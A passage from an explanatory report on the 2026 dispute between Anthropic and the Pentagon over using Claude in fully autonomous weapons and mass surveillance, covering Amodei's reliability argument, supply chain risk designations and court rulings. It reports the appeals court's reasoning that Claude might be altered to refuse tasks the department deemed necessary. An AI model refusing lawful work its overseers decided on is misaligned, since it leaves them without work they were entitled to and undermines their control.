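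Shared hazard assessments work best for dangers that travel with the weapon, such as a battery that catches fire. Other dangers depend on the site. A gun that is acceptable on a desert range may be unacceptable beside an airport, because its rounds fall back to the ground and friendly aircraft fly nearby. A second base can reuse the battery test, but it should assess its own surroundings.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

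In February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company that supplied the Pentagon, declared the evidence of reliability insufficient. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude language models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things, and wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

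The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he considered today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power the fully autonomous kind, and thought using them that way would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that these weapons need safeguards that do not yet exist and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

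Amodei's statement contains no failure rates or test results. His conclusion fits the results of experiments on recognisers in unfamiliar conditions, but those experiments tested specialised software, not Claude. His conclusion also concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, so it does not apply to every autonomous weapon. The Harpy, for example, finds radars without using such a model.

The Pentagon's public replies were mostly about who should have control. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In April Todd Blanche, the attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military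 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A government can reasonably object to a supplier that vetoes lawful uses, but authority over a weapon does not make it reliable. Even under a contract for any lawful use, the Pentagon's own directive would still require it to test the weapon.

Besides cancelling a contract, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which lets it keep the company's products out of defence work. Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results.

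On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down one supply chain risk designation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the designation was invalid under the law it relied on and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

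On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but found them irrelevant under that law. According to the law firm, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

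That concern resembles the engineering problem posed by software updates, since any supplier that can issue them can also change how a tested weapon behaves. Regression tests before each update would detect many such changes, whatever the supplier's motive. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed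 three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint covers more than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. By 4 December there was no news of a decision on the rehearing, and the Pentagon could still forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department.
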